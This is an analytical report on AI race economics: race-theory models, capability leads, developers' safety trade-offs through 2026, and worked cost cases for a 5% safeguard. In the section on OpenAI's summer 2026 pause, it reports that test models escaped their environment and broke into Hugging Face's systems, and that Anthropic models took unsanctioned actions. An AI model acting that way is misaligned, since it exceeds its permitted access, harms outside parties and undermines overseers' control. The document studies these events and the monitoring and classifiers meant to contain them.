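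A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α, while its rival's progress shrinks that profit at a rate β. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up growth of (1 − g) × (α − β). If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − g) × α, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the danger of racing, measured as a rate:

- If the danger is less than (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a slower pace.
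- If the danger is between the two amounts, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If the danger is more than (1 − g) × α, racing isn't stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to g = 0.8, the limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the firms would cooperate when the danger was smaller. They would do so even without a law or concern for the public, because a catastrophe would destroy their own profits.

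When the danger is between the limits, secrecy can prevent cooperation. A firm that keeps new systems private for a long time before release can build a large lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that decide when to stop development permanently. Fudenberg and Koh found that two such firms may both continue until disaster if each takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, or if they have too little trust that the other is willing to stop at all.

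Transparency usually helps in these models, but in Armstrong's it makes the race more dangerous. This is mainly because firms that can respond to each other can reward restraint, whereas Armstrong's teams can use the information only to judge how much safety to give up. Even in *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can do harm, because a firm that will quickly find out if its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

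### Three labs, 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the effect of racing. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their combined expected value would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

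A lab's chance of winning the prize depends on how much earlier it arrives than its rivals. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075, or by about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins with a probability of 55%. A racing lab will accept another month's delay only if slower research reduces the industry's total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

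Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the total gain available to the labs. With three labs, a rate of 0.25% and a prize share of one half, the minimum is 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule it is only 0.25 percentage points, because a delay for everyone doesn't change anyone's chance of winning.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took, along with the number of labs, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs would use half of their compute for capabilities research, and chose κ to make them do so. The model therefore can't show that labs will race this fast. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on the same inputs. The table shows how the race changes when one input changes.

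| Change | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None (three labs) | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 15 months | 81% |
| A head start matters half as much (κ = 0.0375) | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start matters twice as much (κ = 0.15) | 15 months | 81% |

If racing took 36 months instead of 18, development would take 84 months under the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, Gan's formulas imply that development would take about 48 months under that rule. If that chance were below about 12%, or if racing took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make the labs choose to spend half of their compute on research.

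The 5% safeguard makes little difference in the baseline case. Gan assumes that 45% of a lab's compute serves customers, so the safeguard uses 2.25% of all its compute. If one lab took that compute from research, it would arrive about eight days later, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3% to 32.9%. The lower chance of winning and the delay itself would together reduce the lab's expected value by about 0.7%. The delay would also leave more time for safety research, and the lower risk of catastrophe would make up for almost all of that loss, even if the safeguard itself prevented nothing.

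A lab whose leaders ignored the danger would count only the 0.7% loss. That loss would be much larger in a race closer to winner-take-all. If κ were ten times as large, each month of lead would roughly double a lab's odds, and the same eight days would lower its chance of winning to 29.2%.

Using more compute for safety can reduce risk less than expected if labs don't take that compute from research. When Gan raised the share of compute every lab used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs took compute away from customers and raised research's share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. It would have fallen to 4% if a common rule had also limited research.

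One lab slowing down alone reduces risk less than a rule for every lab. If one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and risk would fall about 27% as much as under the rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral commitments, which in their model make rivals slow down and can leave everyone better off. Gan found that rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, rivals may even speed up.

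### How large leads are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a record, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point lead equaled about four months of progress. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 about a week later.

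The four-month and one-week figures measure different things. A gap in scores shows how much better one released model is than another, but a rival may already have a stronger model almost ready. A company deciding whether it can risk a delay needs to know when its rivals will release their next models, and public scores don't show that.

Leads used to last longer. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic had last set a new high in June 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

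The gap also depends on the test. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for the standard version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on these problems in early 2026, so even a large gap on one test can close within months.

The main developers have all been behind at times. Comparing their scores on Epoch AI's index with the trend for the best models gives these ranges for 2024 and 2025:

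| Developer | At its best | At its worst |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead of the trend | 5.7 months behind |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead | 7.2 months behind |
| xAI | 1.0 month behind | 11.5 months behind |

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were about level on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026), which has its own index, put GPT-6.2 Astra second and rated Google's new Gemini 4 Neon only slightly above the company's previous model. Google led Arena's vote-based ranking that month, so the order of the top three depends on the ranking used.

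Open-weight models have usually been a few months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. The best open-weight models in late 2026, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind.

Most of these gaps are longer than the 5 to 10 day delay caused by losing 5% of research compute. Even Fable 5's one-point lead in June equaled 26 days of progress at the usual rate, assuming it wasn't noise in the tests. A closed developer could also lose a week without open-weight models catching up.

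But a week's delay can still decide who releases first. If Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 ten days later, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have set the record instead. Delaying Fable 5 by the weeks or months needed for better biology safeguards could have used up its whole lead.

### Whether being first has paid

The value of a week in first place depends on whether customers stay with the company that gets there first. Choi and colleagues describe two reasons customers might stay, besides switching costs. A developer with more users collects more corrections and unusual questions, which it can use to improve its next model and attract still more users. A developer with a better model can also use it to speed up its own research.

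ChatGPT is the best example of a lasting advantage from being early. It was the first chatbot to become widely popular, and it still led four years later. But Gemini grew quickly despite its late start, and Bing gained no obvious market share from adding a chatbot before Google Search did.

Being first has earned developers even less lasting reward from business customers. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the longest lead on Epoch AI's index, yet OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models fell by almost half between 2023 and 2025, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*. Anthropic set no new highs on the index between June 2024 and June 2026, but by the second quarter of 2026 it had more revenue than OpenAI.

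Quality still mattered. Anthropic's models were especially popular with programmers, and an average over many tests can hide a lead in the work that customers pay most for. Anthropic depends on recent models for most of its revenue, so companies seem to need a good new model every few months, but they don't need to be first every time. In a market like this, a company that is a week late loses some sales, but the delay doesn't decide whether it survives.

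The market could become more like a winner-take-all race if AI sped up research enough for leads to grow by themselves. Little public evidence of this had appeared by late 2026. The top scores on Arena had moved closer together, and developers were overtaking each other more often than in 2023. But companies' unreleased models may be further apart than their public ones.

Even a fixed delay would matter more if progress sped up. In Gan's scenario, the labs take about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway to the final level of capability and three to cover the rest. An eight-day delay therefore leaves a lab about five times as far behind in capability, on average, during the last three months as during the first 15.

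## What developers did when safety cost them something

Since 2024, the leading developers have had to make many of the decisions that models of markets and races are meant to predict. Their public explanations of some of these decisions make it possible to compare what safety cost them, how they stood against their rivals and what they did.

### Budgets, trade-offs and outside pressure

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (August 2026) describes several ways a company could settle such questions. The simplest is a fixed budget. Valuable employees might threaten to leave unless the company did more about safety, and the company might agree to any changes they wanted up to a certain total cost. The employees would then ask for whatever reduced risk most per dollar. If the budget were 6% of inference compute, the company could run the 5% safeguard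 but could not add a second one that used 3%. If engineers cut the first safeguard's compute use to 1%, the company could run both.

Leaders who worry about the same risks as their critics might instead weigh each safety measure's benefit against its overhead. They might hurry only because they think it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. Their company would accept a measure with 20% overhead if it prevented enough harm, and reject one with 1% overhead if it prevented almost none.

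Pressure to adopt safety measures often comes from governments, the public or employees who don't know which measures work best. The company then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may not be the cheapest way to reduce risk. Besides cost, it has to consider how easily outsiders can understand a measure and check that the company has adopted it. It might therefore keep an expensive safeguard that a regulator had asked for and drop a cheap one that nobody was checking.

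### Running costs that companies kept paying

In Anthropic's tests, its first classifiers against jailbreaks cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the extra compute and refusals of harmless requests had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. This is a rare admission that a safety cost restricted a safeguard's use.

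Anthropic could have afforded to keep running its first classifiers, but they would have noticeably reduced its profit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*, Anthropic expected to keep 53% of its 2025 revenue after paying for the servers its paying users needed. At that margin, the first classifiers' 23.7% overhead on every paid request would have taken 21% of its gross profit, while the newer classifiers' 1% would take 0.9%. Anthropic made the method cheaper rather than abandon it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company now says it will keep classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, whatever other developers do.

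Mistaken refusals put more pressure on Anthropic than compute did. Less than three months after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. It kept the safeguards but reduced the drawbacks that customers could see. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) connects the timing to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public.

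OpenAI's monitoring is a larger burden, using roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it applies to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the stronger Astra model, it covers every use of tools. The monitoring can also interrupt work, because OpenAI expects staff to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false.

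OpenAI accepted this cost while it was making heavy losses, so a negative operating margin didn't force it to economize on monitoring.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI also accepted a delay. In July 2026, models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

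It didn't say how much the pause cost, but its accounts suggest an upper limit. At its spending rate in the first quarter of 2026, two weeks of research cost about $1.3 billion. The pause must have wasted much less than that, because other research continued.

OpenAI also moved some of its chips to other work when it restricted Astra. On August 7, early test results suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. Over the following week, the company cut the computing power for Astra-class models by 59.2% and raised it for other models by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If Astra-class models had been using about 23% of the total, the increase for other models would have equaled the cut.

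OpenAI slowed down even though its main rival didn't. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also broken out of test environments that summer, and that the UK's AI Security Institute attributed most of the 19 unsanctioned actions it recorded to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both companies paused some evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). But a week after the Astra results, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

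This is good evidence that a leading developer can accept a delay of weeks without a matching promise from its competitor. It is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because OpenAI needed to secure its research systems for its own benefit. Dafoe's definition of a safety cost excludes anything a company would do to compete better, so only part of the delay qualifies.

The delay also did little visible damage. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, initially limiting access to its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The model still scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Fable 5 had in June.

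Some slow releases weren't the company's choice. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer.

### Models that few customers could buy

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up potential sales by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic offered it to a group of companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Amazon, which hosted the model, also restricted it to approved organizations and gave priority to companies and open-source projects whose software the internet depends on (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

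Anthropic gave up what customers without access would have paid for Mythos Preview. Demand would probably have been high, since the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. WaveSpeedAI, which lists these results, also quotes Anthropic as saying that it didn't plan to make the model generally available but hoped eventually to offer similar models at scale.

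Anthropic was in a good position to wait. It could keep selling Opus 4.6, which was only two months old, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes. The restricted release also introduced the new model to some of the world's largest software buyers. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations but still limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of approved organizations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

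Developers sometimes withhold a model for reasons other than safety. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" and that it had no plans to sell it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it never intends to release, so it may not have given up any sales by withholding this one.

Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice in its dispute with the US Defense Department. The department cut its use of Claude and, as Axios reported in March, labeled the company a supply chain risk, so Anthropic also risked losing other customers that work with the department.

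### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies have also changed their safety rules so that they could do less if competitors did less. OpenAI's rules don't allow it to release a model with a "high" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI published it in April, three months after DeepSeek released a cheap open-weight rival to o1.

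OpenAI set four conditions for loosening its safeguards in response to a rival. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. The condition on overall risk could become easier to meet as the rival became more careless, because a second dangerous model adds less risk once a similar one is available. The promise to stay more protective limits how far OpenAI could follow, but a company only slightly safer than a reckless rival could still be dangerous.

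Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that lets OpenAI loosen its requirements. But the clause hasn't made OpenAI simply follow its competitors. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its requirements while Anthropic was saying that it didn't need to pause.

Anthropic made a bigger change on February 24, 2026, when it dropped its earlier policy's promise to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. It also moved some of its most demanding goals, such as very strong protection against theft of its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguards already in place.

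Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor).

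Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
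| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead applies only when it has little to lose by delaying. In 2026, leads among the top developers often lasted only weeks or months, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody was close behind. A single careless competitor would release it from the second promise. The third promise covers something like the 5% safeguard, but only if a rival adopts it first.

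Anthropic clarified in April that it might also pause in other circumstances. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the policy also requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve Anthropic's assessment of the risks.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. The case shows that competition can change a developer's promises, even when the developer is gaining customers. But Anthropic was avoiding a future cost, since it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others didn't, had not yet arisen. That cost also had no upper limit, because a pause could have lasted as long as the safety problem remained unsolved.

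### Shorter and less frequent tests

Testing is easier to cut unnoticed because outsiders seldom know how much a developer planned. In April 2025, OpenAI faced criticism for shortening its safety tests and releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI said it was using more automated tests because it now improved models more often and needed tests that could keep up, and that experts still carried out deeper checks.

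OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, even though a report costs very little compared with training a model. The company had promised to publish its findings for "each frontier model release", which left it to decide which models counted as frontier.

Anthropic has reduced its testing and security requirements too. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped a rule about how much compute to spend on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated employees trying to steal a model, arguing that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on such thefts.

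These reasons may be good. Dropping a badly designed test can save money without reducing safety. But each change also saved effort, and readers can't tell from the published explanations how much that mattered. Anthropic recorded the changes in a public list, while critics could not find a comparable record for GPT-4.1.

### When the cost is a whole product

By November 2026, employees at both companies were discussing a much larger sacrifice. Drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop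 training new models altogether.

Anthropic depends on recent models for most of its revenue. If withholding the next generation reduced its sales by a fifth, it would lose about $2.3 billion a quarter at its second-quarter revenue level, or 8 to 27 times the cost of the 5% safeguard. The loss could be much larger if a competitor released an equally powerful model.

A company gives up less by keeping a model for internal use than by not training it. It loses sales but can still use the model for its own research, which might improve its position in a race. It could also sell products built on the model without giving customers direct access. But keeping a model internal protects the public less than it seems to. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased.

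OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. But some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

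### Which costs developers paid

The largest developers have mostly paid for safety measures that add a few percent to running costs, and OpenAI has paid more than that for internal monitoring. They have been much less willing to promise an open-ended pause, and are internally divided about giving up a whole generation of models. This fits the idea that companies usually accept small safety expenses but contest large ones. There are exceptions, however. OpenAI omitted a safety report that would have cost little to produce, while Anthropic gave up a government customer and most of the possible sales of Mythos Preview.

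How long a safety measure might set a developer back seems to matter as much as how far. OpenAI could expect its two-week pause to end soon, and Anthropic had other models to sell while it withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause, however, could have stopped its progress for years. Events also matter, as when OpenAI tightened its monitoring after a publicly embarrassing breach. That looks more like a response to pressure than the result of a fixed budget.

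None of these cases shows a developer dropping a safeguard because it cost 5%. The closest is the 23% overhead that restricted the use of Anthropic's first classifiers. But the record is least complete for small costs. A company about to sell shares has good reason to publicize its safeguards and little reason to mention those it rejected. Suppose a company considers 100 inexpensive safety measures, adopts 40 and announces 20. If outsiders discover only 3 of the 60 it rejected, it appears to have accepted 20 out of 23, or 87%, when the true figure is 40%.

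Some of what is known about omissions comes from journalists. The newsletter Platformer, for example, revealed that OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team, which was supposed to help ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026)). The record is also biased in the other direction, because publishing detailed promises exposes a company to more criticism. Anthropic's rewritten policy drew criticism that a company without a policy would have escaped.

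A bigger limitation of the record is that it leaves out some companies. In a set of safety grades reported by Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored far higher than xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba didn't publish a safety framework, so outsiders can't tell whether competition has led them to loosen one. Companies that host other developers' open-weight models hardly appear in the record either, although their thin margins make them the most likely to drop a safeguard over a cost difference of a few percent.

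## Five cases worked through

We can use the evidence on margins, switching and leads to estimate how a 5% cost would affect companies, even those missing from the public record. In the table, five sellers each add the 5% safeguard while their rivals do not. The first three charge $10 per batch of requests, and compute is their only direct cost.

| Seller | Cost of the safeguard | Loss if absorbed | Loss if passed on | Verdict |
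|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller of an open-weight model | 47.5 cents a batch | 95% of gross profit | 60% of gross profit | Decisive |
| Mid-priced closed model | 30 cents a batch | 7.5% of gross profit | 7.1% of gross profit | Depends on the operating margin |
| Leading model for coding agents | 7.5 cents a batch | 0.9% of gross profit | 0.9% of gross profit | Not decisive |
| Chatbot installed by default | 5 cents per user per month | 25% of the profit on each free user | Almost nothing | Not decisive |
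| Laboratory in a race | $1 billion, or seven days of research | 5% of gross profit if it rents chips | 4.8% of gross profit | Not decisive unless it delays research by more than the lead |

### A reseller with a 5% gross margin

Suppose a company rents chips, runs a popular open-weight model on them and sells access at $10 a batch. We assume a 5% gross margin, overheads of 30 cents a batch and an own-price elasticity of 20, which its margin implies. If the company absorbs the safeguard's cost of 47.5 cents a batch, it has only 2.5 cents a batch left to pay its overheads. If it passes the cost on by charging $10.475, it keeps 40% of its sales and earns 20 cents for every batch it used to sell, which still doesn't cover the overheads.

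Its rivals don't need to respond, because they are already cheaper. If they all had to add the safeguard too, and the market elasticity were 0.5, the reseller would lose about 2% of its sales instead of 60%.

The company could absorb the cost and still break even if its gross margin were at least 7.6%. It could also survive by passing the cost on if its elasticity of demand were below 11 or engineers cut the safeguard's overhead below 2.7%.

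A 5% margin is probably low for a large host. Sacra puts the gross margin of Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models and rents out chips, at about 45%. An elasticity of 20 may also be too high for a fast host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found in its tests that more expensive hosts of the same model answered faster but not more accurately. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that 77.1% of default routing settings in its sample put performance ahead of the lowest price. But the safeguard would make the reseller slower as well as more expensive.

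### A mid-priced closed model with a 40% gross margin

This company spends $6 on compute for each batch. The other assumptions are $3 of research and overheads, which don't shrink when sales fall, and a demand elasticity of 2.5. Its operating profit before the safeguard is therefore $1 a batch. Absorbing the safeguard's cost of 30 cents reduces that to 70 cents, and passing it on to customers reduces it to about 71 cents for each batch the company used to sell.

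The company should absorb the cost if raising its price would lose it more than 7.5% of its sales. That could happen if many of its customers used software that automatically picked the cheapest acceptable model. In the short run it would probably lose less than that, since Demirer and colleagues estimate price elasticities just above one.

Most customers who left would probably go to other closed models, whose developers might raise their prices slightly, as in Hotelling's model, or keep them the same to gain customers. Neither response would ruin this company. The cost of the safeguard becomes decisive only if the company's operating margin is below about 3% and no investor will cover the loss.

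A safeguard that adds 20% to inference compute is much harder to afford:

| | 5% safeguard | 20% safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per batch | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Gross profit lost if absorbed | 7.5% | 30% |
| Operating profit per original batch if absorbed | $0.70 | −$0.20 |
| Price if passed on | $10.30 | $11.20 |
| Sales lost if passed on | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| Operating profit per original batch if passed on | $0.71 | $0.01 |

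With the larger safeguard, the company breaks even if it passes the cost on to customers and loses money if it doesn't. On these assumptions, it starts losing money at an overhead of about 20%. Anthropic's first classifiers, at 23.7%, would have made this company unprofitable, although Anthropic's own margin was wide enough to cover them.

With a short-run elasticity of 1.1, the company would still earn about 53 cents a batch after raising its price to $11.20. Managers could conclude that customers had accepted the increase, then lose the rest of the profit as contracts came up for review.

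### The leading model for coding agents

Kahn reports that Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and a cost of $2.4 billion for serving customers, which gives a gross margin of about 85%. Using that figure in this case assumes that coding agents earn the same margin as everything else Anthropic sells.

At that margin, a $10 batch needs $1.50 of compute, and the safeguard adds 7.5 cents. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives an output price of $20 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so passing on the cost would raise the price to $20.15. The margin implies a demand elasticity of 1.18, so this increase would reduce Anthropic's sales by 0.9%. Even the 10% increase in compute from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* would raise the price by only 1.5%.

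Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. If serving customers took the same share of revenue as in the first half, the safeguard would have cost about $127 million. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price cuts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million from the previous quarter, nearly five times the cost of the safeguard. The price cuts may have brought Anthropic some extra usage, but the comparison shows that a company in this position can afford the safeguard.

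Absorbing the safeguard's cost would take less than 10% of gross profit unless the gross margin fell to 33%. A chip shortage would matter sooner, because the safeguard would then reduce Anthropic's capacity to serve customers by 4.8%.

Rivals are more likely to respond with a better model than with a slightly lower price. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which is better at a task. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz thinks a likely reason is that its models compared less well with rivals' for a time.

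Unlike the 5% safeguard, a safety measure that made this model worse at coding could be decisive if it drove away a large customer. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 5% each on average. Losing one of them would cost more than five times as much gross profit as the safeguard.

Delay could also matter more than price. Suppose a coding agent calls the model 200 times to finish a 20-minute task, and the safeguard adds 0.3 seconds to each call. The task then takes a minute longer. A programmer waiting for the result may notice the extra minute but not the 0.75% price rise.

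### A chatbot installed by default

Suppose a company includes its own free chatbot in its phone operating system, and 500 million people use the chatbot. As in the earlier example, each user costs $1.00 a month in compute and brings a profit of 20 cents, which the safeguard reduces to 15 cents. The lost 5 cents per user adds up to $300 million a year. If the company earns $100 billion a year from its other products, the safeguard costs it 0.3% of that.

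Showing about 4% more ads would recover the whole cost. That would be better than absorbing it unless the extra ads drove away more than a quarter of users, which is very unlikely for an assistant already on their phones. Rivals could use the ads against the developer, though. After OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude ad-free.

The safeguard's cost isn't decisive here. A company with no other product would lose all its profit at an overhead of 20%, assuming it couldn't show more ads. A company like Google, which has other profits and runs Gemini on its own chips, could sustain an overhead well above 20%. Wrong refusals are a bigger risk to it than the cost of compute.

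### A laboratory that expects the winner to take everything

Days of delay matter most for this laboratory. Suppose, as before, that moving chips from research to the safeguard would delay the laboratory by about seven days.

Suppose a laboratory has one equally good rival, and the first to finish wins $1 trillion. Without a delay, the laboratory could finish anywhere from 100 days ahead of the rival to 100 days behind, with every gap equally likely. A seven-day delay changes the winner only if the laboratory would otherwise have finished less than seven days ahead. The chance of that is 7 ÷ 200, or 3.5%, so the delay costs the laboratory $35 billion on average.

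Renting extra chips is much cheaper. If the laboratory spends $20 billion on inference during the race and earns $40 billion from customers, the safeguard costs $1 billion, and renting chips is worthwhile for any prize above about $29 billion. The laboratory could also pass the cost on to customers. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, it would lose 4.8% of its sales but no research time.

If the laboratory can't rent more chips, it can serve fewer customers instead. Turning away 4.8% of sales would cost about $1.9 billion, far less than $35 billion. The more its leaders believe in the prize, the more willing they should be to take the chips from customers rather than from research. So a safeguard that uses only inference compute shouldn't decide the race, unless the laboratory has no customers to give up or its leaders wrongly assume that the chips must come from research.

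A laboratory can't always make up the time a safety test takes by spending more money. A 30-day test would change the winner in 15% of cases and cost $150 billion on average. A laboratory that knew its lead could predict the effect of the test, which would lose it the race if the lead was shorter than 30 days and otherwise wouldn't affect its chances.

A rival that learned about the test would probably keep going. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that uncertainty and the risk of a serious mistake normally make it sensible to wait, but the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. The rival might slow down too if it could check that the laboratory had stopped and expected it to stay stopped.

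### Errors that lead to the wrong verdict

Price cuts alone don't show that margins are thin, though people often take them as proof. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending fell from $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.72 in the third, while it was also cutting prices. Adding back the $600 million it attributed to the cuts raises the third-quarter figure only to $1.78, so the cuts explain about a sixth of the fall. Anthropic attributed most of the decline in its margin to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. An argument that lists prices but gives no figure for the cost of serving customers probably relies on the same mistaken inference.

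Applying the market elasticity to a single company makes a safety cost look harmless. With a market elasticity of 0.5, the reseller would expect to lose 2% of its sales when it would actually lose 60%. *State of AI* (2026) reports an even weaker relationship on OpenRouter, where a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. That figure compares different models, so it doesn't predict what happens when one seller raises its price. If it were a company's own elasticity, doubling the price would lose only about 4% of sales. Any estimate that makes a huge price increase look profitable is suspect. The opposite mistake, applying one company's elasticity to a rule that binds all of them, makes the rule look far more expensive than it is.

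A company's share of tokens can fall while its revenue rises, so measuring market share in tokens can make a successful company appear to be losing customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that by July 2026 the four leading US laboratories handled only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their total usage was still rising. If their tokens cost eight times as much as everyone else's, roughly the gap between closed and open models in 2025, they would still have received about 70% of the spending. In one week of August, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, but Luna was far cheaper per token.

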